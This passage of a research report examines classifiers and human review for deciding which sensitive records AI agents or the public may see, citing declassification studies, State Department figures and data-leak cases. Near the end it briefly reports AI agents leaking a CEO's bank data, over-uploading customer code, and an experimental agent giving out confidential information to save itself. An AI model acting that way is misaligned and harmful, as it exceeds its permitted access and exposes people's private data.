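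The comparison may also overstate how well the trained classifiers perform, because the earlier researchers had mixed sentences from all the documents before dividing them into training and test sets. BERT could therefore have been trained on some sentences from a memo and tested on others from the same memo. The evidence for the language models is stronger on the hardest batch of Kagan's files, where the best local method found 75 per cent of the deliberative sentences and the commercial model 83 per cent, while none of the trained classifiers had found more than 60 per cent.

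The models seem to respond to the way officials phrase advice. Of the deliberative sentences that all eight methods got right, 85 per cent contained a word such as "I" or "we", and 75 per cent contained a verb such as "could" or "should". For the harmless sentences that all eight got right, the figures were 35 and 17 per cent. Opinions stated as facts may therefore be harder to detect.

### Why it matters where the model runs

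A classifier that decides what an agent may read has to read every record itself, including the sensitive ones. If it runs on an outside company's computers, the organisation must send that company all these records before it knows which are sensitive. Larooij and Graus consider this often legally or politically untenable for governments with papers that nobody has cleared for release. A company that already pays an outside vendor to store its email may care less, but it would still have to consider the privileged advice and whistleblowers' reports among its files.

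When a small model performs almost as well as a commercial one, there is much less reason to take that risk. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, went further and trained a local model for the task, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen. It learned from 78,358 examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4, and sorts documents into seven categories, including passwords, medical records, financial records and safe documents.

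On 1,000 artificial test documents, a Qwen model with extra training chose the right category 95 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without that training. Four commercial models (two versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 75 and 80 per cent. They also wrongly flagged between 22 and 63 per cent of the safe documents, while the trained model flagged 2 per cent. A set of 48 search patterns, the method many commercial leak-prevention products use, found 84 per cent of the documents with passwords but none of the medical or confidential ones.

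The trained model had an advantage because its training examples used the same seven categories as the test and included safe documents written to look dangerous. On 500 documents from public collections, its lead shrank to 94 per cent against 86 per cent for the best commercial model. It did worse than the commercial models on medical transcriptions, a source not in its training data, though its mistakes there were to label medical records as personal information. Those mistakes would not affect an access rule that blocks both categories.

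Trained models also did better in *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026). The researchers tested how well models could identify personal content in emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. Prompted models with up to 72 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy between 0.52 and 0.57, close to guessing. T5, a smaller model the researchers had trained for the task, reached 0.84.

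But another trained T5 had produced the labels for that test, so the 0.84 partly measures agreement between two T5 models. Against the 1,702 emails that people had labelled, T5's balanced accuracy was 0.72. It found 53 per cent of the personal emails, and 47 per cent of the emails it flagged were personal. Word counts did about as well in 2014 at finding personal information in government records, although the collections are too different for a strict comparison.

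The Enron study also tested filtering search results, which is close to what an office agent needs. The researchers ran 150 searches, removed every result a classifier flagged, and counted the sensitive emails left among the top ten. Without a filter, one common search method returned an average of 0.75 sensitive emails per search. With the trained T5 as the filter, the average fell to 0.29, and the results were as relevant as before. A prompted model with 8 billion parameters hardly reduced it. The machine-made labels probably overstate T5's performance here too, but the experiment suggests that a filter can remove many sensitive results without making a search less useful.

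All the commercial models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may well misread the text less often. But better models will not help where the text lacks the relevant information or the people who labelled it disagreed.

### When the answer is in the file

A classifier can also score well by relying on secrecy markings left in the text. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, many of which still had markings such as "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph. With these markings in place, a classifier based on word counts was about 99 per cent accurate. On a sample of 16,000 cables without them, its accuracy was 86 per cent and BERT's was 89 per cent.

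If a company trained a classifier on documents that staff had stamped "Confidential", the classifier could learn to detect the stamp. It would then miss a confidential paragraph pasted into an email without the stamp. The company needs a classifier to find such paragraphs, since a simple search would find the stamp.

### When sensitive material is rare

In most of these tests, sensitive texts were far more common than in ordinary files. They made up 52 per cent of the cables that Zainab and colleagues used and 29 per cent of the White House sentences. Larooij and Graus, like the researchers who had marked the sentences, left out one batch because only 8 per cent of its sentences were deliberative, though that batch was probably the most like real work.

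The precision figures would not survive a move to ordinary files. The best local method in Larooij and Graus's study wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of the harmless sentences. This can be worked out from its precision and recall:

1. It found 80 per cent of the 1,291 deliberative sentences, or about 1,033.
2. Since 54 per cent of its flags were right, it must have flagged about 1,906 sentences in all.
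3. The other 873 flags fell on harmless sentences, of which there were 3,211, and 873 is 27 per cent of 3,211.

If an organisation ran this method on 100,000 sentences, of which 2 per cent were sensitive, the method would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 sensitive sentences and miss 400. It would also flag about 26,700 of the 98,000 harmless sentences, so fewer than 6 per cent of its flags would be correct. The table gives the same calculation for other classifiers.

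| Classifier | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, reasoning with hard examples | 1,600 | 400 | 26,700 | 6% |
| Trained BERT, White House sentences | 1,420 | 580 | 10,400 | 12% |
| Local model, vote | 800 | 1,200 | 4,700 | 14% |
| Trained BERT, diplomatic cables | 1,730 | 270 | 7,900 | 18% |

Even with Dobrovolskyi's false alarm rate of 2 per cent, a classifier would raise 1,960 false alarms here, so about half its flags would be wrong if it caught every sensitive item.

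The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when the mixture of texts changes. Much of what ordinary files contain is plainly harmless, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier to classify. When Baron and colleagues added paragraphs from documents that any reviewer would dismiss at once, such as newspaper articles, the classifiers' F1 scores fell, because a program that processes each paragraph in isolation can classify newspaper text as a policy recommendation.

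As at the Kennedy Library, low precision matters less if a person checks every flag. Reviewers would have almost three-quarters fewer sentences to read, and the 71,700 sentences that the local model did not flag would contain 400 sensitive ones, or about 0.6 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If the organisation instead uses the flags to block an agent directly, the agent loses access to more than a quarter of the harmless sentences.

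Blocking whole documents would be worse still. If each harmless sentence independently has a 27 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-sentence memo has a 96 per cent chance of at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain memos, so the real figure would be lower, but a rule that withholds any document with a flagged sentence would still hide much of a company's harmless correspondence.

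### Thresholds at the State Department

The US State Department uses a classifier on its old cables. It trained the classifier on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. Government Executive (2023) reported about 96 per cent agreement with human reviewers on more than 78,000 cables. Federal News Network quoted an official, Eric Stein, as saying the model was 97 per cent as accurate as people.

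Those figures are less impressive than they sound. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) reported in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster by the department's own staff, that 98 per cent of the 1998 cables were eventually declassified. A program that declassified every cable without reading any would therefore have matched the final decisions 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, it is hard to judge the "93% accuracy" in predicting classification on a slide in Columbia University History Lab's *History Lab AI*, which doesn't give the share of documents that were classified.

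The department's more detailed figures are better evidence. Jeffery Charlston wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that in the test on the 1997 cables, the software was right about 99.29 per cent of the cables it marked for declassification and 81.43 per cent of those it marked for withholding. So nearly one in five of the cables it marked for withholding could have been declassified. Charlston called this overprotectiveness deliberate.

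The department also used two thresholds so that the software did not have to decide every case. A cable that scored below 0.10 could be declassified, one above 0.90 was a candidate for continued secrecy, and a person read everything in between. On the first run through the 121,536 cables from 1998, the software proposed opening 72,891 and withholding 1,427, and left 47,218 undecided. After reviewers checked a sample and the data scientists retrained the model on the results, the undecided share fell from 39 to 8 per cent.

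The published percentages don't include the model's recall, but the poster allows a rough estimate. Reviewers checked 2,037 of the cables that the retrained model had marked for opening and disagreed with 0.5 per cent of its decisions. The department eventually accepted the model's decision on 80 per cent of all the cables, or about 97,000. If the same error rate applied to all of those, almost 500 cables were opened that a reviewer would have withheld. The department withheld about 2,400, so the process would have missed about one sensitive cable in six. The estimate rests on only about ten disagreements, and an earlier check of the model's most confident decisions found an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so the true share could be much smaller.

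Companies could copy the two thresholds and set them for each type of record according to the harm that wrongly releasing or wrongly withholding it would do. The threshold for releasing whistleblowers' reports to an agent should therefore be much stricter than the one for meeting notes.

The US State Department had years of consistently formatted cables to use as training data, each with a decision by a trained reviewer. According to its *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the department chose cables for the first trial partly for that reason, and people still watch for new topics that the model has not learned. A company could not so easily assemble such data. Few companies have ever recorded why a file was restricted, and access lists are a poor substitute because many are wrong.

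### Disputed labels

Every score so far measures agreement with a human judgement, and people often disagree about sensitivity. Kappa, a measure of agreement between two people, is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the British study of 2014, pairs of assessors who judged the same 150 records had a kappa of 0.55. Two lawyers who marked 447 of the White House paragraphs for Baron and colleagues had a kappa of 0.67, disagreeing about 75 paragraphs, or one in six.

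The lawyers found that many of their disagreements concerned "talking points", the notes that staff prepare for an official's public appearance. American case law on these is not settled. In 2018 the federal district court in Washington reasoned in one case that staff who draft such notes need to know their advice will stay private, and in another that protecting the notes would hide too many public statements from the law. A classifier trained on one lawyer's markings would have learned one side of an unsettled legal question, and a test against the other lawyer's markings would have counted the resulting differences as errors.

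Some apparent machine errors are actually human labelling errors. Souza and colleagues checked the unclassified cables that their classifiers rated most likely to be secret, and found hundreds whose classification had been recorded wrongly. One was a report on Japanese worries about American inspections of nuclear facilities, whose text showed that it was confidential. Dobrovolskyi had two reviewers examine cases in which the trained model disagreed with the test's label. In a sample of 200 documents, they attributed 15 of the 25 disagreements to the label.

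In the State Department's second check of the 1998 cables, reviewers agreed with only 58 per cent of the model's proposals to keep a cable secret, when the data scientists had expected 85 per cent. This happened because the reviewers had misinterpreted the guidance on declassification. Stehle and colleagues report that the problem went away once the department explained its policy to them again.

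Souza and colleagues point out that the consistency of a classifier's training data limits its accuracy. If reviewers withhold records without asking whether release would do harm, as the Public Interest Declassification Board found that American agencies did, a classifier that reproduces their decisions perfectly will also withhold too much.

Some text is also sensitive because of facts it doesn't contain. Souza and colleagues mention travel bookings and visa applications that look routine unless the reader knows that the traveller was on a secret mission. Larooij and Graus suggest that giving the model the surrounding document might help, but the surrounding text would not explain such a booking. A classifier would also have no reason to flag the notice about clearing 40 desks at Brenda's company, which is harmless on its own.

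People agree much more about concrete categories. The two reviewers who relabelled Dobrovolskyi's documents were checking for things like passwords, card numbers or medical notes, and their kappa was 0.98. Classifiers also do best on these categories. They have done worst on the judgements about opinions and diplomatic harm, on which the lawyers and the British assessors disagreed.

Before a company trains or buys a classifier, it should have two people who know the business mark the same 200 files separately, which would take a day or two. If they agree about passwords and payroll data but not about "strategy", the company can leave the first two to a classifier and write a clearer rule for the third. For example, the rule could cover any file that mentions a deal the company has not announced. Two people are much more likely to agree on that than on whether a file is strategic.

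## How much does machine assistance help human reviewers?

A company can use a classifier without leaving the decision to it. It can show reviewers the predictions while they read, use the predictions to choose which files people read first, or let people skip most files and check only a sample. Having people read less saves the company more time but makes it depend more on the classifier being right.

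### Reading with a prediction on the screen

*How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) tested whether sensitivity predictions help people who still read every document. The eight participants knew politics or international relations and the British Freedom of Information Act, but were not professional reviewers. After an hour's training and some practice, each participant read 60 real government documents, marked any that contained personal information or could harm international relations, and highlighted the sensitive passages. The work took each of them between 15 and 19 hours.

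Participants read three batches of 20 documents. An expert reviewer from a government department had judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive. One batch came with no predictions. For another, the researchers made up predictions that were right about three of the five sensitive documents and 12 of the 15 harmless ones. This is a balanced accuracy of 0.7, about as good as the real classifiers of the time. For the remaining batch, the predictions matched the expert's decisions exactly. The order of the batches varied, and participants did not know how accurate the predictions were.

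| Help given | Sensitive documents found | Harmless documents left alone | Balanced accuracy | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 68% | 0.50 | 151 |
| Predictions with balanced accuracy 0.7 | 58% | 80% | 0.69 | 260 |
| Perfect predictions | 85% | 77% | 0.80 | 244 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 37.9 per cent with the imperfect predictions and 60.0 per cent with the perfect ones, while speed rose by 72.2 and 61.6 per cent respectively. The accuracy gains look large partly because the participants started so low. Without help, they flagged about a third of the sensitive documents and about a third of the harmless ones, which is about as accurate as chance. They were not guessing, though, because they agreed with one another about as often as expert reviewers had in an earlier study. They seem to have shared an idea of what was sensitive that differed from the experts'.

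Part of the gain may also come from differences in difficulty between the documents. Everyone read the same 20 without help, and if that batch happened to be the hardest, some of the improvement attributed to the predictions would be due to the other documents being easier.

### Did the reviewers defer to the machine?

With the imperfect predictions, the eight participants together found 23 of a possible 40 sensitive documents and correctly judged 96 of 120 harmless ones not to be sensitive. If they had copied the predictions, they would have found 24 and judged the same number of harmless ones correctly. On average, then, participants who read the documents were no more accurate than the predictions alone.

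However, not all participants copied the predictions. Two found four of the five sensitive documents, so each must have caught at least one that the predictions had missed. Three found only two, so each must have overruled at least one correct warning. No participant accepted all the perfect predictions either. Participants overruled about one in five of these, and were wrong each time by the experts' standard. Most of these mistakes were harmless documents that participants marked as sensitive.

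The researchers also showed a confidence score beside each prediction. They had assigned the scores more or less at random, so a high score was no better evidence than a low one that the prediction was correct. Participants still tended to agree more with predictions that had higher scores. The differences between particular score levels were not statistically significant, but eight people are too few to rule out a real effect.

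The experiment's conditions probably discouraged participants from simply accepting the predictions. The researchers had warned them that the predictions could be wrong, asked them to highlight the text that justified a flag, and checked their work during the sessions. An employee with 300 files to clear before lunch would have more reason to click "agree". Sensitive documents were also fairly common in the experiment, at one in four. In an ordinary shared drive, a reviewer might accept 50 "harmless" predictions in a row and stop checking the files.

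McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could hire less experienced reviewers, give them predictions, and keep the experts for high-risk documents. The experiment gives only limited support for this. With realistic predictions, the participants still missed more than four in ten sensitive documents, and nobody has shown how much predictions help experts.

### Where the time goes

The predictions saved time mainly when participants agreed with them. Participants who judged a document sensitive read it at 120 words per minute without a prediction, 165 when the prediction agreed with them and 116 when it did not. For documents they judged harmless, the speeds were 224 without a prediction, 288 when it agreed and 188 when it did not. False alarms slowed participants down, probably because they went back to look for a sensitive passage they thought they had missed. Only the increase from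 120 to 165 was statistically significant, so the other differences are less certain.

False alarms matter more when sensitive material is rare. The best local model in Larooij and Graus's study wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of harmless sentences. At the speeds above, reviewers dealing with that many false alarms would get through harmless text at about 252 words per minute, 12 per cent faster than without help. With Dobrovolskyi's false alarm rate of 2 per cent, they would be 27 per cent faster. A company that wants to save its reviewers' time should therefore care about precision as well as recall.

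Even with the full 72 per cent gain in speed, reviewers would have too much to read. Brenda's employer needed 50 people for a year to read its five million pages, and with predictions on the screen it would still need 29. Saving much more than that would mean leaving most of the files unread.

### Which files to read first

Lawyers searching for evidence already use software that ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant to the case, and people read only those near the top. McDonald and colleagues point out that this approach does not transfer directly to government records, because British departments expect to go on reading everything they release. Ranking still matters if staff will not reach the end of the queue, because it determines which documents they read.

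In 2018 the Glasgow researchers proposed reviewing the documents most likely to be harmless first, so that an archive can open as many as possible in the hours it has. It also helps that participants in the 2020 experiment got through harmless documents much faster than sensitive ones.

In 2015, Berardi and colleagues used the classifier's likely mistakes to rank documents by how much a human check could be expected to improve the results. According to McDonald and colleagues, this raised the F2 score of an earlier Glasgow classifier by 14 per cent.

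A company can apply the same reasoning with its own estimates of harm. Suppose a file has probability p of being sensitive, wrongly releasing it to an agent does harm R, and wrongly withholding it does harm W. If nobody reads the file, the expected harm is p × R from releasing it and (1 − p) × W from withholding it. The company would choose the option with the lower expected harm, and that lower figure is the most harm a reviewer could prevent by reading the file. Dividing it by the reading time gives the file's priority for review. The figures in this example are invented, with the harm of withholding an ordinary harmless file set at 1.

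| File | p | R | W | Cheaper option without review | Remaining cost | Minutes to read | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project minutes | 5% | 10 | 1 | Release | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |
| HR spreadsheet | 10% | 20 | 2 | Withhold | 1.80 | 20 | 0.09 |
| Whistleblower's complaint | 95% | 100 | 1 | Withhold | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 |

The minutes come first because they are quick to read and a mistake would matter. The complaint comes last, although it is the most dangerous file, because the company can withhold it without reading it and will almost certainly be right. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly, which the Glasgow participants did not, so the real savings would be smaller.

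The best order for reviewing files also depends on whether the agent can use them before they are reviewed. If a company blocks every file until someone has reviewed it, the agent can't use helpful files in the meantime, so reviewers should begin with files that are probably harmless and that many people need. If the company has already connected the agent to everything, the agent may disclose information it shouldn't before anyone has reviewed it, so reviewers should begin with the files that could do the most harm.

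In the system that McDonald and colleagues described in 2019, the classifier learns from a reviewer's decisions on each batch of documents, then makes new predictions about the rest. This suits a company with no past decisions to train on, but the classifier may also learn a reviewer's prejudices. If it came to associate an ethnic group with terrorism, for example, officials might close a disproportionate share of the records about that group. The researchers recommended monitoring the predictions for such patterns. They also preferred simple models, whose predictions they could trace to particular words, because public bodies are legally accountable for what they release or withhold.

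### One year of diplomatic cables

The US State Department has gone furthest in leaving records unread. Its two thresholds, which sent doubtful cables to people and let the software propose an answer for the rest, had their first full use on the classified cables of 1998. American Historical Association and Stehle and colleagues give figures for each step:

1. In March 2023, reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables, and data scientists retrained the model on their decisions.
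2. The software scored all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes, work that would have taken the review team a year. It proposed declassifying 60 per cent of the cables and left 39 per cent undecided.
3. Reviewers checked 1,587 of the proposed releases and agreed with 99.9 per cent. They also checked as many withholdings as the software had proposed, and agreed with 86.9 per cent. Both results were slightly better than the data scientists had expected.
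4. The scientists retrained the model on these checks and ran it again. It now proposed declassifying 91 per cent of the cables and withholding 1 per cent, and left 8 per cent undecided.
5. In a second check, reviewers disagreed with 0.5 per cent of the new releases. They also disagreed with many of the 405 withholdings they checked, because they had misread the guidance.
6. People ended up checking every proposed withholding, every undecided cable and a random sample of the releases.

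The department accepted the software's answer for about 80 per cent of the cables, and people decided the rest. Charlston, who ran the review programme, put the saving in labour at more than 60 per cent after counting the data scientists' time. The saving was less than 80 per cent because the cables left to people were the hard ones and somebody had to build the model.

The software could declassify a cable that nobody had read, but a person had to read a cable before it could be withheld. This is because the law opens records at 25 years unless an official finds a reason to keep them closed. A person could therefore catch any wrong withholding, while most wrong releases would go unnoticed. If a company made people check only the releases, harmless files would stay hidden from its agents without anyone knowing.

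### What half a per cent amounts to

The department accepted the software's answer on about 97,000 cables. A reviewer would have withheld an estimated half a per cent of them, or about 490. The sample contained only about ten disagreements, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 230 to 880. The department claims 99 per cent accuracy, give or take one point, which would allow as many as 1,900 such cables.

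Most of these errors probably came from the retraining. In the first run, the software proposed declassifying 60 per cent of the cables, and reviewers disagreed with 0.1 per cent of the sample. After retraining, it proposed declassifying 91 per cent, and the disagreement rate rose to 0.5 per cent. If the error rate for the original cables stayed the same, about 1.3 per cent of the newly added proposals were wrong, more than ten times the earlier rate. The department saved its staff from reading tens of thousands of cables, but the software was least reliable on those cables.

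The 0.5 per cent figure may be too low for two reasons. The reviewers who misread the guidance had wanted to declassify 170 cables that the policy protected, out of the 405 they checked. If they also checked the releases with the same misunderstanding, they would have approved some of those too easily. The reviewers may also have known what the software proposed, since Charlston describes them as "confirming those results". The Glasgow participants' judgements moved towards the predictions they saw, so reviewers who know the proposed answer may find fewer faults in it.

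However, a disagreement does not prove that a release was dangerous. The cables were 25 years old, and experts often disagree about sensitivity. The department would also have made mistakes if people had read every cable, though nobody has published how many. To find the 490, reviewers would have had to read the other 97,000, or about 200 for each one found. That would still be productive compared with the Energy Department's search for nuclear secrets, which found one page in 30,000. Whether it would be worth the money depends on what the 490 cables contain, which is not clear from the published figures.

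A company that uses thresholds can avoid some of this uncertainty by mixing files the classifier would release with files it would block, and asking reviewers to judge them all without seeing its predictions. It can also have a second person judge some of the same files, to check that the reviewers understand the rules before using their judgments to evaluate the classifier.

### Why cables were an easy case

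Cables had advantages for the software besides their uniform format and years of past decisions. They were digital from the start, so the department did not have to scan paper and correct scanning errors. According to Stehle and colleagues, cables rarely contain personal correspondence, and reviewers rarely have to black out passages. The software could therefore decide about a whole cable, which is much simpler than finding a sensitive paragraph within it. Email is less regular and comes with attachments. Eric Stein, a State Department official, told Federal News Network that the technology starts to struggle with PDFs, photographs and video.

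The software had trouble even with some cables, those containing other agencies' information. The department continued to use keyword searches to find such passages and refer them to the agencies that owned them. In a company, the equivalent would be a file written by one department that quotes another's secrets, like the paragraph from the restructuring plan pasted into an email.

What is sensitive also changes from year to year. A model trained on cables from 1995 and 1996 had no examples of reporting on India and Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998. Concerns had also changed between 2020 and 2021, when reviewers made the training decisions, and 2023, when the department was applying them. Reading a sample of each new year's cables before running the model was meant to correct for both problems. The department says other agencies should plan for the cost of regular retraining.

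Retraining gets harder each year because people now read mainly the cables that are hard for the software to classify, and a model trained only on those would learn little about ordinary ones. If the department trained the next model on all the accepted decisions, that model would learn the last one's mistakes as if they were reviewers' decisions. Having people judge a random sample for themselves every year avoids both problems. A company would need such a sample more than once a year, because its files change faster than diplomatic history and every reorganisation or acquisition creates new secrets.

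### Official projects since 2024

By June 2024 the State Department's software had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department was trying it on other kinds of file. Publication is slower. The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) shows that in the year to March 2025 the department was still posting cables from 1997 on its website in monthly batches. In December 2024, officials told a committee of outside historians that they wanted AI to speed up the declassification of documents for the government's published history of its foreign policy, and that they hoped for results in 2025 (Office of the Historian, *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024*, 2024). The department had regularly briefed this committee on its review methods. PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) reports that the department cancelled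 the meetings planned for September and December 2025, so historians lost a chance to ask how often the software is wrong.

In May 2025 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), part of the University of Maryland, told the Public Interest Declassification Board that it was testing AI models on real data to find out which could assist with declassification. It hoped to extend them to freedom of information requests and to checking what former officials want to publish. In July the CIA showed the board several tools that automate parts of its own declassification process. The briefing was classified, so outsiders cannot tell how well the tools work.

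The same board heard about a less ambitious project that may help just as much. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, is combining its guides to what must stay secret into one that staff can search online. Confused guidance explained the worst result in the cable review, so clearer rules could improve both reviewers' decisions and the training of classifiers. The US Air Force has a project called Battering Ram to digitise hundreds of such guides. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, the project's eventual aim is for the system to make "classification decisions on its own".

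British officials have concentrated on supporting reviewers and clearing out worthless files. *Using AI to process digital records*, by FCDO Services, which reviews the Foreign Office's files, describes a system launched in April 2019 that learns from reviewers' past decisions. FCDO Services was also working with the Treasury to see whether the system suited that department's records. The paper gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

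The Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review* describes a tool that scores files by the words in them and recommends which to delete as redundant, outdated or trivial. The team considered machine learning but had too few labelled files to train a model. Staff adjust the word list for each collection, because a term that marks an important document from 2005 may not mark one from 2022. They also test a random sample, and may use the tool only if it wrongly recommends deleting fewer than 1 per cent of files. In the team's tests, the error rate was about 1 per cent for people and probably less than 0.6 per cent for the tool.

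In July 2022 the Cabinet Office used the tool to destroy 1,663,180 files. If the 1 per cent limit applied to the destroyed files, it would have allowed about 16,600 files worth keeping to be lost permanently. A company could use the same kind of tool to move old and trivial files out of its agents' reach instead of deleting them, and restore files if someone needed them.

The savings that officials report for machine-assisted records review probably come from deciding what to keep, not from sensitivity review. According to *AI for accountability*, an article from the British public research funder UKRI, an AI system at the Cabinet Office reviewed over 11 million records in one cycle. A person reviews about 200,000 a year, so the backlog would have taken one person 59 years, and the article puts the avoided cost at £2.2 million. The article also describes joint work on sensitivity review,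 which makes the savings easy to misattribute. But its figure for a person's yearly output matches the one in the Cabinet Office's description of its deletion tool, which the office says is not meant for sensitivity review. Deciding what to keep is easier because the tool can often recognise an empty or trivial file without understanding it.

In 2026, work at Britain's National Archives has been more about design than results. In April it hosted a workshop on government records and AI, where speakers included the Glasgow researchers and officials from the Cabinet Office and the US National Archives (Zhao, 2026, *Government Records and AI*). John Sheridan of the British archive told Jaillant, Kidd and Zhao (2026), for *Sifting the Digital Heap*, that he expects such systems to work as a series of sieves. Simple tools would check file types and pick out names, more capable models would examine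 what remains, and experts would receive the records that need judgement.

A company could filter its files in stages, starting with the fastest. A pattern search for passwords and card numbers takes almost no time, so it can cover every file. A classifier running on the company's own machines can then score the text, and people can read the files where their review would help most. Each stage should have its own random check, because a file that the password search wrongly blocks never reaches the people who could have released it.

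## What happens when records are misjudged?

An error rate counts every misjudged record equally, although most do little harm and a few do a great deal. The harm from wrongly releasing records is fairly well documented, because victims sue and regulators investigate. Wrongly withholding records is seldom documented this way, so the evidence about it is thinner and comes mainly from inquiries after something has gone badly wrong.

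### The hidden worksheet

In August 2023 someone asked the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI), under the Freedom of Information Act, how many officers and staff it had at each rank. The figures were harmless, but staff had compiled them in a file exported from the personnel system. Before publishing the file, they deleted the other worksheets they could see but left a hidden one with the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 officers and staff. Six employees failed to notice it, according to Lewis Silkin's *PSNI faces £750,000 fine from ICO over major data breach* (2024), a law firm's note on the case.

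The table intended for publication was fine, but nobody had properly checked the file containing it. Copying the table into a new document would have avoided the problem. Agents make this mistake easier to repeat, because their text-extraction software may well read hidden worksheets and old comments that an employee opening the file would not see.

The file was online for less than three hours. Local Government Lawyer's *Police force issued with £750k fine for “serious” data breach* reports that six days later the police were assuming that dissident republicans had it. These small armed groups reject the Northern Irish peace settlement and regard police officers as targets. Many officers had gone to great lengths to conceal their work, and the ICO's *PSNI facing a £750k fine following spreadsheet error* (2024) describes a "tangible fear of threat to life".

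The ICO fined the police £750,000. It said in *What price privacy*, a statement on the force's website, that the fine would have been £5.6 million if it had not wanted to spare public money. Even the larger sum would have been a small part of the cost. The force spent £3.4 million on payments of up to £500 a head for home security, according to Echo Live's *PSNI fined more than €900,000 for ‘egregious’ data breach*. The Irish Times' *PSNI officers and staff affected by data breach offered £7,500 compensation each* (2026) reports that £119 million was set aside for compensation from April 2026, or about £12,500 for each name in the worksheet. A law firm that represented the claimants, quoted in Police Professional's *More than £40m paid to officers and staff over PSNI data breach* (2026), said that by May more than 5,000 people had accepted £7,500 each, over £40 million in all, and several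 hundred were still pursuing their own claims.

The leak also contributed to the resignation of the chief constable, Simon Byrne (Echo Live, *More than 1,000 apply for security payment following PSNI data leak*).

### Afghan applicants and Kennedy-era staff

In February 2022 a British official had made almost the same mistake. The Ministry of Defence was handling applications from Afghans who had worked with British forces, feared for their lives and wanted to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. The official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's systems to get help checking some applicants, believing it held about 150 names. It held the details of nearly 19,000 applicants, most of them hidden. The ministry found out in August 2023, when someone posted a few of the entries on Facebook.

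Again, nobody had looked through the whole file before sending it. The ministry had also chosen to manage the applications in spreadsheets, so any extract might contain the full list.

The government then obtained a court order that barred anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself, in case publicity led the Taliban to look for the list. The order lasted until July 2025, so for almost two years it kept most of the people on the list from learning that they had a reason to take precautions.

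When the order ended, the defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that a secret scheme to bring the Afghans at greatest risk to Britain had cost about £400 million so far and would cost about £850 million in total. Two months later, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, said the ministry had not given it enough evidence to be confident in the £850 million figure, which left out legal costs and compensation.

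Nobody can say how many people were hurt because of the leak. In a survey that the charity Refugee Legal Support submitted to Parliament in 2025, 49 people said that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of it, though respondents usually could not know how the killers had found their victims. Paul Rimmer, a retired official who reviewed the risk for the government, concluded that the Taliban already had plenty of other information about their former enemies, and that being on the list was unlikely to make someone a target by itself. He also thought that the court order and the secret scheme might have made the list more valuable to the Taliban. If he was right, the ministry spent much of the money on a smaller danger than it had feared, but it could not have known that in 2023.

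The third case came from an effort to correct excessive secrecy. President Trump had said that nothing in the files on President Kennedy's assassination should be blacked out, and in March 2025 the US National Archives published more than 60,000 pages of them. The pages contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people. Many were former congressional staff who had investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, and some were still alive and working.

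Earlier reviewers had blacked out some passages to protect secrets and others to protect privacy. The decision to lift the redactions removed both kinds, and officials had about a day to prepare the files after Trump announced the date. A search for nine-digit numbers would have found most of the harmful details. The government offered the people affected free credit monitoring and new Social Security numbers, but it could not change their dates of birth. A company that decides it has hidden too much from its agents could make the same mistake by lifting a whole set of restrictions at once without checking the reason for each one.

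### Agents that told the wrong people

In 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a technology company, connected an AI agent called Grok Bot to his bank account. The agent exposed his balances and spending in Slack, his company's chat system. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

Users can create several assistants, called Bots, and Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises a separate one for each distinct job. Each Bot has its own name, conversation and working context, but they share a computer. A user might reasonably but wrongly assume that a Bot talking to his colleagues cannot repeat information held by the Bot that looks after his money. Mac had presumably agreed to both the bank and Slack connections, and either would have been harmless alone. The setup lacked the check on recipients that Bhatt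 and colleagues recommend.

Agents also release records to their own makers. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that, in one test, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from the same group of companies, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary. Customers who wanted help with a few files had in effect handed over a large part of their code. In November 2026, Dent's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reported that a flaw in Grok Build had let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including the company that makes it.

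In an experiment by the British mathematician Hannah Fry, an autonomous agent called Cass gave out confidential information. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) treats the result as a lesson in bad incentives and borrowed identities. One staged case doesn't show how often agents do this at work. The accidents are better evidence that it happens, though their consequences are much less clear than those of the Northern Irish leak.

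### Warnings that stayed in one office

The best-known investigation of wrongly withheld information is the 9/11 Commission's official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa for the United States. By March it knew that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not ask for the two men to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI began to look for them only then.

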